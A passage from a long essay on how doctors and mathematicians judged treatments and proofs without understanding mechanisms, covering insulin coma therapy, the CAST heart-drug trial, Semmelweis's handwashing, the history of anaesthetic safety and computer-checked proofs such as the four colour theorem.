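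Bourne attacked the treatment in a 1953 *Lancet* paper, "The insulin myth". He argued that insulin at best hastened recoveries that would have happened anyway, and that nobody had shown the insulin was responsible. Nine of the 14 letters in reply defended the treatment, several of them with stories of patients who had got better. One correspondent wrote that clinical experience mattered more than any figures. Others wrote that the outlook in schizophrenia was so poor that doctors had to use the best treatment they had, which assumes that the treatment was better than nothing.

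In 1957, Brian Ackner, Arthur Harris and A. J. Oldham published a controlled trial in which they randomly assigned 50 patients to daily comas induced with either insulin or barbiturates, a type of sedative. Both groups were treated in the same sort of unit and received the same attention, so only the drug differed. The people who judged the outcome did not know which drug a patient had received. The two groups did equally well.

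The trial was small, with only 25 patients in each group. If insulin had raised the discharge rate from 47% to 82%, as the Canadian figures suggested, a trial of that size would have had roughly a three in four chance of detecting the difference. Ackner and his colleagues could therefore cast serious doubt on the large effects supporters had reported, but could not rule out a small one. They also could not tell whether the whole regime of comas and care was better than ordinary hospital life, and concluded only that insulin was not "the specific therapeutic agent".

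Some of insulin's defenders replied that nobody had seriously claimed it acted on the disease itself, but psychiatrists had been teaching that it did. *In the shadow of the "psychopharmacological revolution"* reports that psychiatrists in Vienna believed repeated comas starved diseased nerve cells of sugar. The reply also weakened the case for the comas, because if attention was what helped, hospitals could have provided it without them. Bourne made this point in *Insulin Coma in Decline* (1958), suggesting that the treatment had caught on because it gave patients daily personal care "suitably disguised as a physical treatment".

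Freudenthal and Moncrieff show that there were good reasons to doubt insulin coma therapy long before the trial that is often credited with ending it. A hospital in New York State had compared 330 patients and found no difference between those who had insulin and those who did not. Before Bourne wrote, American researchers had also run a controlled trial comparing insulin comas with barbiturate comas, a placebo procedure and general care, and had found little difference among the four. *Insulin Coma Therapy* compares 89 patients with a closely matched group who did not have insulin, and reports slightly better results for the group without it. Most hospitals gave up the treatment only when chlorpromazine, a much easier drug to use, became available. Michael Shepherd, who later attacked lithium, thought that psychiatrists had simply followed the fashion.

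### The heart drugs in the CAST trial

Psychiatrists never agreed on how insulin coma was supposed to work, but cardiologists had a much more convincing account of why the drugs encainide and flecainide should. After a heart attack, many people have premature beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. The two drugs suppress premature beats, so many doctors prescribed them, expecting them to save lives.

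The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to test this reasoning. The investigators first gave each patient one or more of three drugs to see whether the premature beats went away. About three quarters of the patients responded, and only they entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. This design favored the drugs, because they had already suppressed the premature beats of everyone in the main trial.

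The investigators stopped the use of encainide and flecainide in 1989 because too many patients were dying. According to the final figures in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Disordered heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo, and causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 and 5. The third drug, moricizine, went into a second trial, which also ended early because of higher mortality.

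Cardiologists were right that premature beats predicted sudden death and that the drugs suppressed them. But premature beats may be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, and a drug that suppresses them may also do something fatal. Cardiologists had relied on a surrogate, meaning an outcome that is easier to measure than the one people care about and is expected to change with it.

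Doctors would not have discovered the mistake in ordinary practice. Fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about as common in patients who took the drugs as in those who didn't, so there was little warning before the drugs killed someone. A doctor who treated 20 such patients for ten months could expect one or two deaths with the drugs and perhaps one without them. Since all 20 had recently had heart attacks, an extra death would not have surprised anyone.

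However, *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that reports from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. These reports were direct evidence that a drug for arrhythmias could cause them in the patients most at risk.

When the investigators published their final results, they could not explain why the drugs had killed people. Doctors were right to act on the harm without waiting for a mechanism, but they may then have gone too far. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the ban to a related drug, propafenone, and to kinds of heart disease that CAST had not covered. Most CAST patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had undergone procedures to reopen or bypass blocked arteries, which are common now. A trial can show harm, like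 benefit, only for the kinds of patients it tested, and the drugs might be safer for others than the guidelines assume.

### Semmelweis and handwashing

Good treatments that doctors have refused are much harder to count. Few people run trials of treatments their profession has rejected, so most wrong refusals probably leave no record. Ignaz Semmelweis is famous because later discoveries showed that he was largely right.

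In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in the First Clinic and midwives in the Second, and women were assigned to one or the other by the day they arrived. Many more women died in the First Clinic, mostly of childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth. In March 1847 a professor at the hospital died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed much the same damage as the women's. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the autopsy room to the maternity ward. In mid-May he had them begin washing their hands in a chlorine solution.

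Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the First Clinic's mortality from his records.

| Period | Deaths | Women admitted | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 2,117 | 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847, under an assistant who did few autopsies | 75 | 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847, after Semmelweis returned | 57 | 312 | 18.3% |
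| May 1847, when washing began | 36 | 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849, with washing | 122 | 6,189 | 2.0% |

If the death rate of the early 1840s had continued, almost 700 women would have died in the last period instead of 122. In 1848, the only full calendar year of handwashing under Semmelweis, mortality was 1.3% in both clinics.

Mortality had already fallen in the winter of 1846, before anyone washed their hands, and a sceptic could cite this against Semmelweis's theory. But Semmelweis, who regularly dissected women who had died, had just handed over to a colleague who rarely did dissections with his students. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis came back. This fits his theory very well, and it also means that he had probably infected many of the women himself.

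The data had other problems. Healthier women tried to avoid the First Clinic because of its reputation, which would exaggerate the difference between the clinics. In bad months, on the other hand, the First Clinic sent its sick women to other wards, where their deaths did not count toward its total. Semmelweis wrote that these transfers stopped after washing began. Stang and colleagues calculate that transfers could account for the improvement only if the clinic had sent away another 360 dying women in 1848, eight times the number who died there. They consider this unrealistic.

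Stang and colleagues offer several explanations for the resistance. The most important here is that Semmelweis could not point to an accepted cause. Most doctors attributed childbed fever to bad air or to atmospheric and cosmic conditions, and accepting his view meant giving up both theories some 30 years before anyone could show them a germ. Doctors were also not yet used to settling medical questions by counting. Semmelweis did not publish his full account until 1861, and it was long-winded and repetitive. He also insulted his opponents.

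The long delay gave doctors elsewhere a fair reason for doubt, because they had only short notices by his colleagues to judge by. His theory was also too narrow at first, since it treated corpses as the only source. In October 1847 several women fell ill after doctors had examined a patient with a discharging cancer, and he later widened the theory to include any decaying matter. But neither problem was a good reason for a clinic to refuse to try chlorine washing for six months, since the trial would have risked sore hands and refusing it risked continuing to kill about one woman in ten.

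More doctors accepted handwashing than the popular story suggests. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, a reassessment from 2025, concludes that most European clinicians rejected Semmelweis's theory but that many adopted the washing. In Britain, where doctors already thought childbed fever was contagious, some were using chlorine before they heard of him. In Vienna, washing officially continued under his successors, who opposed his theory, yet mortality in the First Clinic rose to 9.1% in 1854. Semmelweis suspected that his successors had encouraged students to ignore the rule. If he was right, the lack of a convincing explanation did harm because it made people careless about a procedure they had nominally accepted.

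### Signs visible at the time

To help judge whether doctors could have told these cases apart, the table compares what they could have known about each one before the decisive evidence arrived. For lithium, that means what was known after Cade's first report.

| | Insulin coma, before 1953 | Heart drugs, before 1987 | Handwashing, 1848 | Lithium, 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the patients | Doctors, who preferred recent cases | Doctors | Nobody; the whole clinic washed | Cade |
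| Main outcome | Improvement and discharge, often judged by the treating doctors | Premature beats | Deaths | Improvement, judged by Cade |
| Contrary evidence | Several studies with no benefit | New rhythm disturbances | Mortality had fallen once without washing | None on mania, but a serious risk of poisoning |
| Mechanism | Several theories, no agreement | Widely accepted | None accepted | Cade's own, which was false |

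Mechanism was the least reliable basis for judging a treatment. The treatment with the most convincing mechanism killed people, and the one that saved the most lives conflicted with every accepted theory. Mechanisms are still useful for suggesting what to test, but an argument from mechanism can fail at an unchecked step even when every checked step is sound.

The choice of outcome was a better guide to whether a treatment worked. Semmelweis counted deaths, which did not depend on a doctor's hopes. Insulin's supporters counted discharges, which they partly controlled, and cardiologists counted irregular heartbeats as a substitute for deaths. It also mattered which patients seemed to benefit most. Insulin appeared to work best in people who were likely to recover anyway and hardly at all in others. Cade's first patient had been ill for a long time, so his recovery was harder to attribute to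 luck.

Deaths in the First Clinic rose and fell with autopsies, much as that patient's mania had returned when he stopped taking lithium. When an outcome changes along with its suspected cause, that is good evidence if people are watching the right outcome. But the heart drugs would have easily passed such a test if doctors had looked only at premature beats.

In 1949, lithium still had much in common with insulin coma, and a careful reader could not have been sure which treatment would last. The sensible response to both was a randomised trial. Insulin coma killed perhaps one patient in a hundred, and it was indefensible to keep using it for years after several comparisons had shown no benefit.

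Signs are easy to find in four cases when the outcomes are already known. Larger samples at least support the emphasis on random assignment. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* describes a 2005 study in which John Ioannidis followed up 45 highly cited papers that had reported an effective treatment. Later research contradicted seven of them and found a smaller effect in seven more. Those 14 included five of the six papers that had not used random assignment, but only nine of the 39 that had. Another sample consisted of 408 randomised trials that editors had selected for their validity and relevance to family doctors. After 12 to 17 years, new evidence had overturned 9% of them.

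## Making a treatment safe without knowing how it acts

Doctors learned that ether worked long before they learned how to use anaesthetics without killing patients. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and the man lay quietly while a surgeon cut a tumour from his neck. Chance could not explain such a result, so a few demonstrations were enough to show that ether worked, without a randomised trial. *Operations Without Pain* records that instrument makers in London were producing ether inhalers by December.

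In late 1847 the Edinburgh obstetrician James Young Simpson introduced chloroform, which was stronger than ether. He gave it on a handkerchief, without any apparatus, and it soon almost replaced ether in Europe. *An Anglocentric History of Anaesthetics and Analgesics* dates the first chloroform death in Britain to 28 January 1848. Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old who lived near Newcastle, needed a toenail removed. Her doctor put about a teaspoonful of chloroform on a cloth and held it over her face, and after half a minute she seemed insensible. When the operation began, she kicked and her lips turned white, and she died within two minutes.

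### John Snow and the dose of chloroform

John Snow, a London doctor now better known for his work on cholera, had warned earlier that month that chloroform keeps taking effect after a patient stops inhaling it. He was also trying to measure the dose. In *On narcotism by the inhalation of vapours* (1848), he described exposing animals to known amounts of vapour and working out how much their blood had absorbed at each stage. He used these results to estimate the amounts for an adult.

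| Chloroform in the blood | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0.7 ml | The mind wanders and movements are unsteady |
| 1.1 ml | Insensible enough for most operations |
| 1.4 ml | Completely insensible, with relaxed muscles |
| 1.8 ml | Breathing stops |
| 2.1 ml | The heart stops |

In *On the fatal cases of inhalation of chloroform* (1849), Snow used these figures to explain the deaths. Air that has passed over a soaked handkerchief can leave so much chloroform in the lungs that the blood absorbs another 0.7 millilitres after the doctor takes the handkerchief away. That extra amount could stop the breathing of a patient who had already absorbed an ordinary surgical dose of 1.1 millilitres, or the heart of one who had absorbed 1.4. A patient might therefore have already inhaled a fatal dose by the time he became insensible, which was when supporters of the handkerchief thought the doctor could safely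 stop.

Snow showed his audience the effect of diluting chloroform vapour. He put a small bird in a jar of the vapour, and it died in half a minute. He then put another bird in a jar six times as large with the same amount of chloroform. It lost consciousness after about two minutes and recovered when he took it out.

In *On the cause and prevention of death from chloroform* (1852), Snow described listening to animals' hearts while they inhaled chloroform vapour of known strength. A cat breathing about 4% chloroform stopped breathing after 16 minutes, but its heart beat for another minute, and a few gasps revived it. Above 8%, the heart and the breathing usually failed at about the same time, and the animals seldom recovered. Snow therefore used an inhaler that supplied between 5% and 6%. He had checked this strength by weighing the inhaler before and after a measured quantity of air passed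 through it, and he could dilute the vapour further with valves. Patients took three or four minutes to become insensible, which left time to notice if something was going wrong.

Snow could do all this without knowing how chloroform stops pain, but he was too confident that an overdose explained the deaths. Kidd, in *On the Nature of Death from Chloroform* (1860), thought that patients died more often in minor operations and after small doses than in major surgery. Richardson, in *Administration of Anæsthetics* (1895), counted 48 deaths from anaesthetics in a year, mostly from chloroform. Of the 48, 37 occurred before the operation began. Snow could have replied that a fresh handkerchief gives off its strongest vapour at the start, but an overdose was still not the obvious explanation for deaths among patients who were barely asleep.

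### The Hyderabad commissions

Edward Lawrie, a British army surgeon in Hyderabad, India, had been taught that chloroform was perfectly safe if the person giving it watched the patient's breathing. The article *Hyderabad Chloroform Commission* (1890) says he wanted to prove his old teacher, James Syme, correct. The Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, paid for the research. According to *The Hyderabad Commission on the Action of Chloroform*, the first commission experimented on 141 dogs and concluded that chloroform never affected the heart until breathing had stopped.

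Many doctors were not convinced, so *The Lancet* sent Lauder Brunton, an eminent London physician, to join a second commission in 1889. *The "Lancet" and the Hyderabad Commissions on Chloroform* reports that this commission used 430 animals, including monkeys, and reached the same conclusion.

They were wrong about the heart. In 1911 Goodman Levy, a London doctor, showed in cats that chloroform can make the heart unusually sensitive to adrenaline, which the body releases in fear or pain. The two together can cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood. APSF's *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology* stresses that this happens under light rather than deep chloroform anesthesia. This puts a frightened patient who has had only a few breaths in particular danger, as well as one who feels the first cut. Greener may have died this way, though nobody can now be sure.

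The commissions went wrong mainly because they studied deaths from overdose rather than deaths under light anaesthesia. Brunton told the British Medical Association, in a talk printed in *Discussion on Anæsthetics in the Therapeutic Section of the British Medical Association*, that their conclusions rested on some 600 experiments, all fatal. An animal that inhales chloroform until it dies passes through the light stage quickly and usually dies of an overdose, which tends to stop the breathing first. Snow had seen the same thing in cats. The experiments were good evidence about overdoses, but they left light anaesthesia largely untested, and more experiments of the same kind would not have helped. *Progress in Medicine* (1894) notes that the commissions also tried to stop the heart with various kinds of shock and failed. That probably reassured them, but the animals may have been too deeply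 anaesthetised for the shocks to work.

Even for overdoses, the claim that the heart "never" stopped before the breathing was too strong. Snow had recorded three animals whose hearts stopped first, and *A Note Concerning the Action of Chloroform* (1890) quotes an earlier British committee that had seen hearts fail at least as soon as breathing did.

Doctors' evidence at inquests also gave a clue, which they did not recognise, that the most dangerous stage was before the patient was fully anaesthetised. Gaddes writes in *The New Theory of the Action of Chloroform* (1890) that witnesses often testified that the patient had not been fully anaesthetised, to show that the doctor had not given too much.

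Lawrie could also point to his own experience, which Morgan's *The Administration of Anesthetics* (1895) reports as more than 50,000 uses of chloroform without a death. *Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia* describes a German survey that found one death in every 1,924 uses, and at that rate Lawrie should have seen about 26. His technique may have been unusually good, but Morgan also warns that doctors were often unwilling to report deaths. Lawrie's advice to watch the breathing was sound and must have saved some patients from overdoses, but telling doctors that they need not worry about the heart did harm. Some doctors went on using chloroform until the middle of the twentieth century.

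### Beecher and Todd's survey

Individual doctors' tallies could not show how dangerous anaesthesia was, because a doctor with a bad record had little reason to publish it. Beecher and Todd (1954), in *Study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, reviewed all 7,977 deaths among 599,548 surgical patients at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. About one patient in 75 had died, usually of the disease that had brought them to hospital, but Beecher and Todd judged that anaesthesia had caused or contributed to one death for every 1,560 patients, about 384 in all. They calculated that in 1952 anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many Americans as polio did.

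Their most disputed finding concerned muscle relaxants, drugs related to the arrow poison curare. These drugs paralyse patients so that surgeons can work more easily. Anaesthesia killed about one in 370 patients who received a relaxant and one in 2,100 who did not. In *Halothane*, Cullen (1964) recalls a "tremendous emotional reaction", in which some surgeons and anaesthetists banned the drugs.

The survey could not show that relaxants were poisonous, because doctors may have given them to sicker patients who were having bigger operations. A paralysed patient can also die because nobody helps them breathe properly, and anaesthetists later put much of the blame on this. They kept using relaxants and became better at ventilating patients. As with insulin coma, the comparison lacked random assignment, so it justified further investigation but could not reliably identify the cause.

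### Minimum alveolar concentration

In 1965 Edmond Eger and his colleagues in California gave anaesthetists a standard measure of dose, the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC. It is the concentration of an anaesthetic gas in the alveoli, the small air sacs of the lungs, at which half of patients do not move in response to a standard painful stimulus, usually a cut in the skin. John Severinghaus, who worked with Eger, recalls that the idea came up over lunch (*In conversation with…John Wendell Severinghaus*). He suggested the abbreviation because it sounded like Mach, the ratio of a plane's speed to the speed of sound.

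*The Effect of Pregabalin on the Minimum Alveolar Concentration of Sevoflurane* describes how researchers measure the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC). They adjust the gas until its concentration in the last part of each exhaled breath, which comes from the alveoli, reaches a chosen level. They hold it there, make a surgical cut and watch for movement. If the patient moves, the next patient gets a slightly higher concentration, and if not, a slightly lower one. If patients repeatedly keep still at 2.0% and move at 1.8%, the MAC is about 1.9%.

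The method works because gas spreads from the lungs through the blood to the brain until its pressure is nearly the same in all three. Once the concentration has been steady for long enough, an anaesthetist can tell from the patient's breath how much has reached the brain, without knowing how the drug acts there. Anaesthetists can also use the same test to compare the strength of very different drugs. The MAC of halothane is about 0.75% and that of sevoflurane about 2%. For nitrous oxide it is 104%, so at normal pressure even the pure gas is too weak for surgery by itself.

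At the MAC, half of patients still move, which is too many for surgery, but about 1.3 times that dose keeps roughly 95% still. According to *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia*, people need less if they are older, pregnant, cold or sedated, and more if they have a fever or are alcoholics. Researchers learned all this by observation. *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors* describes Eger's work as the benchmark for almost 50 years, during which there was no accepted theory of how the drugs act.

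MAC's serious weakness is that it measures movement rather than consciousness. In 1993 researchers removed the forebrains of rats and found that the animals needed about the same concentration of anaesthetic as before to stop them moving. Anaesthetics evidently prevent movement largely by acting on the spinal cord, so a motionless patient may still be conscious. Anaesthetists use a separate, lower measure called MAC-awake, which is the concentration at which half of patients no longer respond to a spoken command.

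### Monitoring and the fall in deaths

A patient given the right dose can still die if the breathing tube comes loose. From 1978 researchers began asking anaesthetists about mistakes and near misses as well as deaths. In several such studies cited by Paté-Cornell in *Patient risk in anesthesia*, most mishaps involved human error. Near misses are far more common than deaths, so people can learn from them sooner. However, the reports are voluntary and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, so they are more useful for identifying dangers than for estimating how often they occur.

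In 1985 the nine Harvard teaching hospitals began requiring a minimum level of monitoring, after their malpractice insurer had asked which accidents were preventable. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) lists the rules. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. An alarm had to sound if the breathing circuit came apart. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards in 1986, and almost all American anaesthetists followed them.

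The direct evidence for the standards is weak. Islam and Auerbach report in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that Harvard had 11 major accidents due only to anaesthesia in over a million cases between 1976 and 1988, only one of them after the standards came in. But about three quarters of the cases came before the standards, so even if the standards had no effect, there was roughly a one in five chance that at most one of the 11 accidents would happen afterwards.

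A randomised trial with 20,802 patients tested the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger. Doctors noticed more episodes of low oxygen when they used it, but deaths and complications were no less common. But the trial was far too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths from anaesthesia. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, each group would have had about one such death, and researchers would need nearly a million patients to have a good chance of detecting a halving of the rate.

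*Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review in which oximeters reduced episodes of low oxygen by 33% to 67%. Low oxygen is a surrogate for death, as premature heartbeats were in the CAST trial. It is a better surrogate because severe lack of oxygen kills people, and because an oximeter clips onto the finger and does not add a drug that might also kill them. Anaesthetists were probably right to adopt oximeters on this evidence.

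Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries*, combined 87 studies with more than 21 million anaesthetics.

| Period | Deaths due to anaesthesia alone, per million | All deaths around surgery, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 | 10,603 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 52 | 4,533 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 34 | 1,176 |

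On these figures, 94% of the fall in deaths due to anaesthesia alone came before the 1990s, and the monitoring standards probably came too late to explain most of it. But the middle figure may be too low. In *Has Anesthesia Mortality Been Decreased?* (1990), Richard Keenan cites studies from Finland, Canada and France that found rates of about 100 to 200 per million in the late 1970s and early 1980s. If those are right, between a fifth and a half of the fall came later.

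Even that later share is not all due to monitoring. Anaesthetists also had better training, safer drugs and machines that were harder to misuse, and patients received better intensive care. Deaths around surgery from all causes fell by a factor of nine, nearly as much as deaths due to anaesthesia alone, which suggests that much of the improvement was not specific to anaesthesia. Incident reports helped people decide what to fix, but nobody has measured how many lives that saved. Bainbridge and colleagues could not separate the causes because the studies did not record enough detail.

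Anaesthesia is now very safe in rich countries. The Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists' *Safety of anaesthesia* (2024) reports 164 deaths related to anaesthesia in about 10.5 million procedures in most of Australia from 2018 to 2020. That is one in 64,000, about one-fortieth of Beecher and Todd's rate, although the college accepts that its committees may miss some deaths. Anaesthesia alone caused 30 of the 164 deaths, or one in 350,000 procedures. In Britain, fewer than one in 100,000 healthier patients having planned operations die after a cardiac arrest around the time of surgery, according to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *At the Heart of the Matter*.

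### Four practices

Anaesthetists made their drugs safe without a theory of how they acted by measuring the dose, watching the patient, recording failures and restricting who could give the drugs. In two of the early chloroform deaths that Snow studied, people without medical training had given the drug. The first item in the American standards of 1986 requires qualified staff to be present throughout. Psychiatrists made lithium safer in much the same way once they could measure it in the blood.

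Some of the best evidence that practice matters more than theory comes from poorer countries, where doctors used many of the same drugs and knew as much about how they worked as doctors elsewhere. Bainbridge and colleagues found that anaesthesia alone caused 141 deaths per million in less developed countries in the 1990s and 2000s, compared with 25 in more developed ones. Patients in poorer countries may have been sicker when they reached surgery, which would explain part of the gap. But differences in equipment and training are a more plausible explanation for the rest than differences in understanding how the drugs work.

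These practices work best when a harm appears quickly and someone can see it. An anaesthetist can notice within a minute that a patient has stopped breathing, but some harms are invisible during the operation or appear years later.

### Awareness during surgery

A patient who has had a muscle relaxant cannot move or speak, so a conscious patient may look just like an unconscious one. The patient may not remember being conscious, and those who do may not tell anyone. Estimates of how often patients are conscious under anaesthesia therefore depend heavily on how researchers ask about it.

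Rolf Sandin and his colleagues in Sweden interviewed 11,785 patients up to three times after surgery and reported in 2000 that 18 had been aware during the operation, about one in 650. In 2014 a British national audit, which counted only patients who reported awareness without being asked, found about one in 19,000. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the two groups of patients, but much of it probably arises because only the Swedish study asked patients about awareness.

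Interviews also miss patients who were conscious but forgot. To find them, researchers can use a tourniquet to keep the relaxant out of one forearm and then ask the patient to squeeze a hand. In a study published in 2017, 12 of 260 patients squeezed when asked after doctors had put in a breathing tube. More than 160 years after Morton's demonstration, researchers were still working out how often anaesthesia failed to keep patients unconscious.

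### Possible harm to infants' brains

In 2003 researchers reported that common anaesthetics killed nerve cells in young rodents and left the animals with lasting deficits. Doctors had by then anaesthetised millions of small children without noticing anything similar, but this was weak reassurance, because anaesthetists seldom see a child again and nobody can tell whether one child's IQ would otherwise have been a few points higher.

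Comparing children who had surgery with those who did not gave worrying but unclear results. *Neurodevelopmental Effects of General Anaesthesia on the Developing Brain* describes a study in which children anaesthetised before the age of three were 1.87 times as likely as other children to have poor language comprehension. But anaesthesia may not be the cause, because children who need an operation may differ from others in ways that also affect their language.

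The GAS trial dealt with this problem by choosing an operation that doctors can do with or without general anaesthesia. Between 2007 and 2013, researchers at 28 hospitals in seven countries randomly assigned 722 infants who needed hernia repair to receive either a general anaesthetic or an injection that numbed the lower body while they stayed awake. The general anaesthetic lasted a median of 54 minutes.

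At the age of five, the average IQ was 99.0 in the children assigned to general anaesthesia and 99.1 in the others. After adjustment, the difference was statistically compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 2.6. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore a difference of up to 5 points. About 15% of the children were lost to follow-up, and the injection failed in 19% of those assigned to it, which could have hidden some harm. *General anesthesia in children and long-term neurodevelopmental deficits* notes that other analyses showed no sign of bias from either problem.

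The results appeared in 2019, 16 years after the rodent experiments. They are good evidence that a single anaesthetic of about an hour does not noticeably lower intelligence, but most of the children were boys. The trial also did not test long or repeated anaesthetics, which the FDA had warned about in 2016, based largely on animal experiments. *The effect of sevoflurane anesthesia for dental procedure on neurocognition in children* offers some reassurance about longer anaesthetics. Children under seven who had a median of 130 minutes of general anaesthesia scored 103.1 six months later, against 103.6 for those who had only a local anaesthetic.

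Intelligence may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Perioperative management of infant inguinal hernia surgery* cites a later analysis of several studies, which found that a brief or single anaesthetic had no measurable effect on intelligence, but that parents of children who had received one reported more behaviour problems. Parents who know their child had an anaesthetic may look harder for problems, but they may also notice some that an IQ test would miss.

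## Checking a proof that no one can read through

A mistake in a proof harms no patient, so it can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. The proof was short enough for anyone to read, yet mathematicians accepted it for about a decade before Percy Heawood found a missing case. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 by using a computer to work through what Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, calls "quite literally, a billion cases".

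### The four colour theorem

Appel and Haken followed Kempe's plan, which was still usable despite his mistake. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer regions. The proof need only consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at every junction. Euler's formula implies that the regions of such a map average slightly under six sides, so at least one has five or fewer.

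Suppose this region has three sides. Erase one of them, so that the region merges with a neighbour, and colour the smaller map with four colours. Then put the side back. The region's three neighbours use at most three colours, so one is left for the region, and the map did not need five colours after all. If the region has four sides, erase two opposite ones. The two neighbours on those sides then get the same colour, which again leaves a colour for the region. Five sides are harder, because the neighbours may use all four colours. Kempe tried to free one by swapping two colours throughout a patch of the map. In some cases he needed two swaps, and he overlooked that one swap can interfere with the other.

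Later mathematicians replaced the single five-sided region with larger fragments of a map, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. George Birkhoff showed in 1913 that a cluster of four five-sided regions is reducible. To prove the theorem, mathematicians needed a list of reducible configurations that was also unavoidable, meaning that any smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one of them. Because such a map cannot contain a reducible configuration, the list would prove that no map needs five colours.

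A computer can show that a configuration is reducible by examining the ring of regions around it. In the simplest cases, the program confirms that every colouring of the ring either extends to the regions inside or can be changed into one that does by swaps like Kempe's. A ring of 14 regions has 199,291 essentially different colourings, so checking them by hand would be impractical.

Mathematicians use a method called discharging to show that a list is unavoidable. They give each region a score of six minus its number of sides, so a five-sided region scores 1 and an eight-sided region scores −2. Euler's formula implies that the scores add up to 12. They then move points between nearby regions according to fixed rules. The total is still 12, so at least one region must end with a positive score. Finally, they check every neighbourhood in which this could happen and find a configuration from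 the list in each.

Appel and Haken did this second part by hand, with more than 300 rules and about 10,000 cases. Critics worried mostly about the computer, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that its use had made mathematics partly experimental. But Gonthier notes that people found several small errors in the part done by hand. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a German student, found a more significant one after checking about 40% of that part for his thesis. Appel and Haken repaired the errors and published a corrected version as a book in 1989. It was reassuring that they could repair every known error, but this was weak evidence that the pages nobody else had checked were correct.

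In 1993 Robertson, Sanders and two colleagues decided to convince themselves that the four-colour theorem was true. They began to read Appel and Haken's proof but "very soon gave this up", they write in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994). They would have had to enter about 1,400 diagrams into a computer by hand, and that would have tested only the less controversial part of the proof. They thought it would be easier, and more fun, to write their own proof on the same plan, and doing so took them a year. They needed 633 configurations, about half as many as Appel and Haken, and only 32 discharging rules. A person could check their discharging argument in a few months, or a computer in a few minutes.

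A new proof was better evidence than another reading of the old one, because people who reread an argument can easily repeat its author's mistakes. A flaw in the plan the two proofs shared would have affected both, but the plan is short enough for many people to have checked it. The remaining risk was that the programs did not do what their authors thought.

Georges Gonthier, at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, dealt with this by writing the whole proof, including the computations, for the proof assistant Coq, finishing in 2005. His proof has about 60,000 lines, and he writes that people may read them "for insight or even entertainment" but need not review them for correctness. To be sure of what he proved, a reader needs to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, about 230 lines in all. The reader must still trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that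 built it, but thousands of people use these for other purposes and would probably notice frequent errors.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way a grocer stacks oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, part of which he had done with his student Samuel Ferguson. Hales had reduced the problem to several thousand possible arrangements of spheres around a central one, and a computer ruled out every arrangement that might have been denser than Kepler's.

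The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. After four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain it was correct, but that the panel could not certify the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". In 2005 the journal published the part that people could read.

Although 99% is high for a single theorem, mathematicians build on one another's results, and an argument that depends on 70 theorems, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, has about an even chance of containing a false one. The figure was the opinion of a specialist who had read the text carefully but could not check the rest, and it was not based on any record of how often such panels are right.

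In 2003 Hales started a project called Flyspeck to write the proof in a form that proof assistants could check. He expected about 20 years of work, but he and 21 co-authors finished in August 2014. In 2010 Hales and several colleagues had published a list of errors in the original text, all of which they could correct. The team did one part in the proof assistant Isabelle and the rest in another, HOL Light, so the result still depended on people making sure that a statement carried from one to the other meant the same in both.

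### Lam's search for a projective plane of order 10

Hales gave referees 250 pages of argument to read, but Clement Lam's result depended almost entirely on a computer search that found nothing. A projective plane of order 10 would be a system of 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line, in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. In 1989 Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz of Concordia University in Montreal announced that no such plane exists. They had searched for years, and the last stage took about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer.

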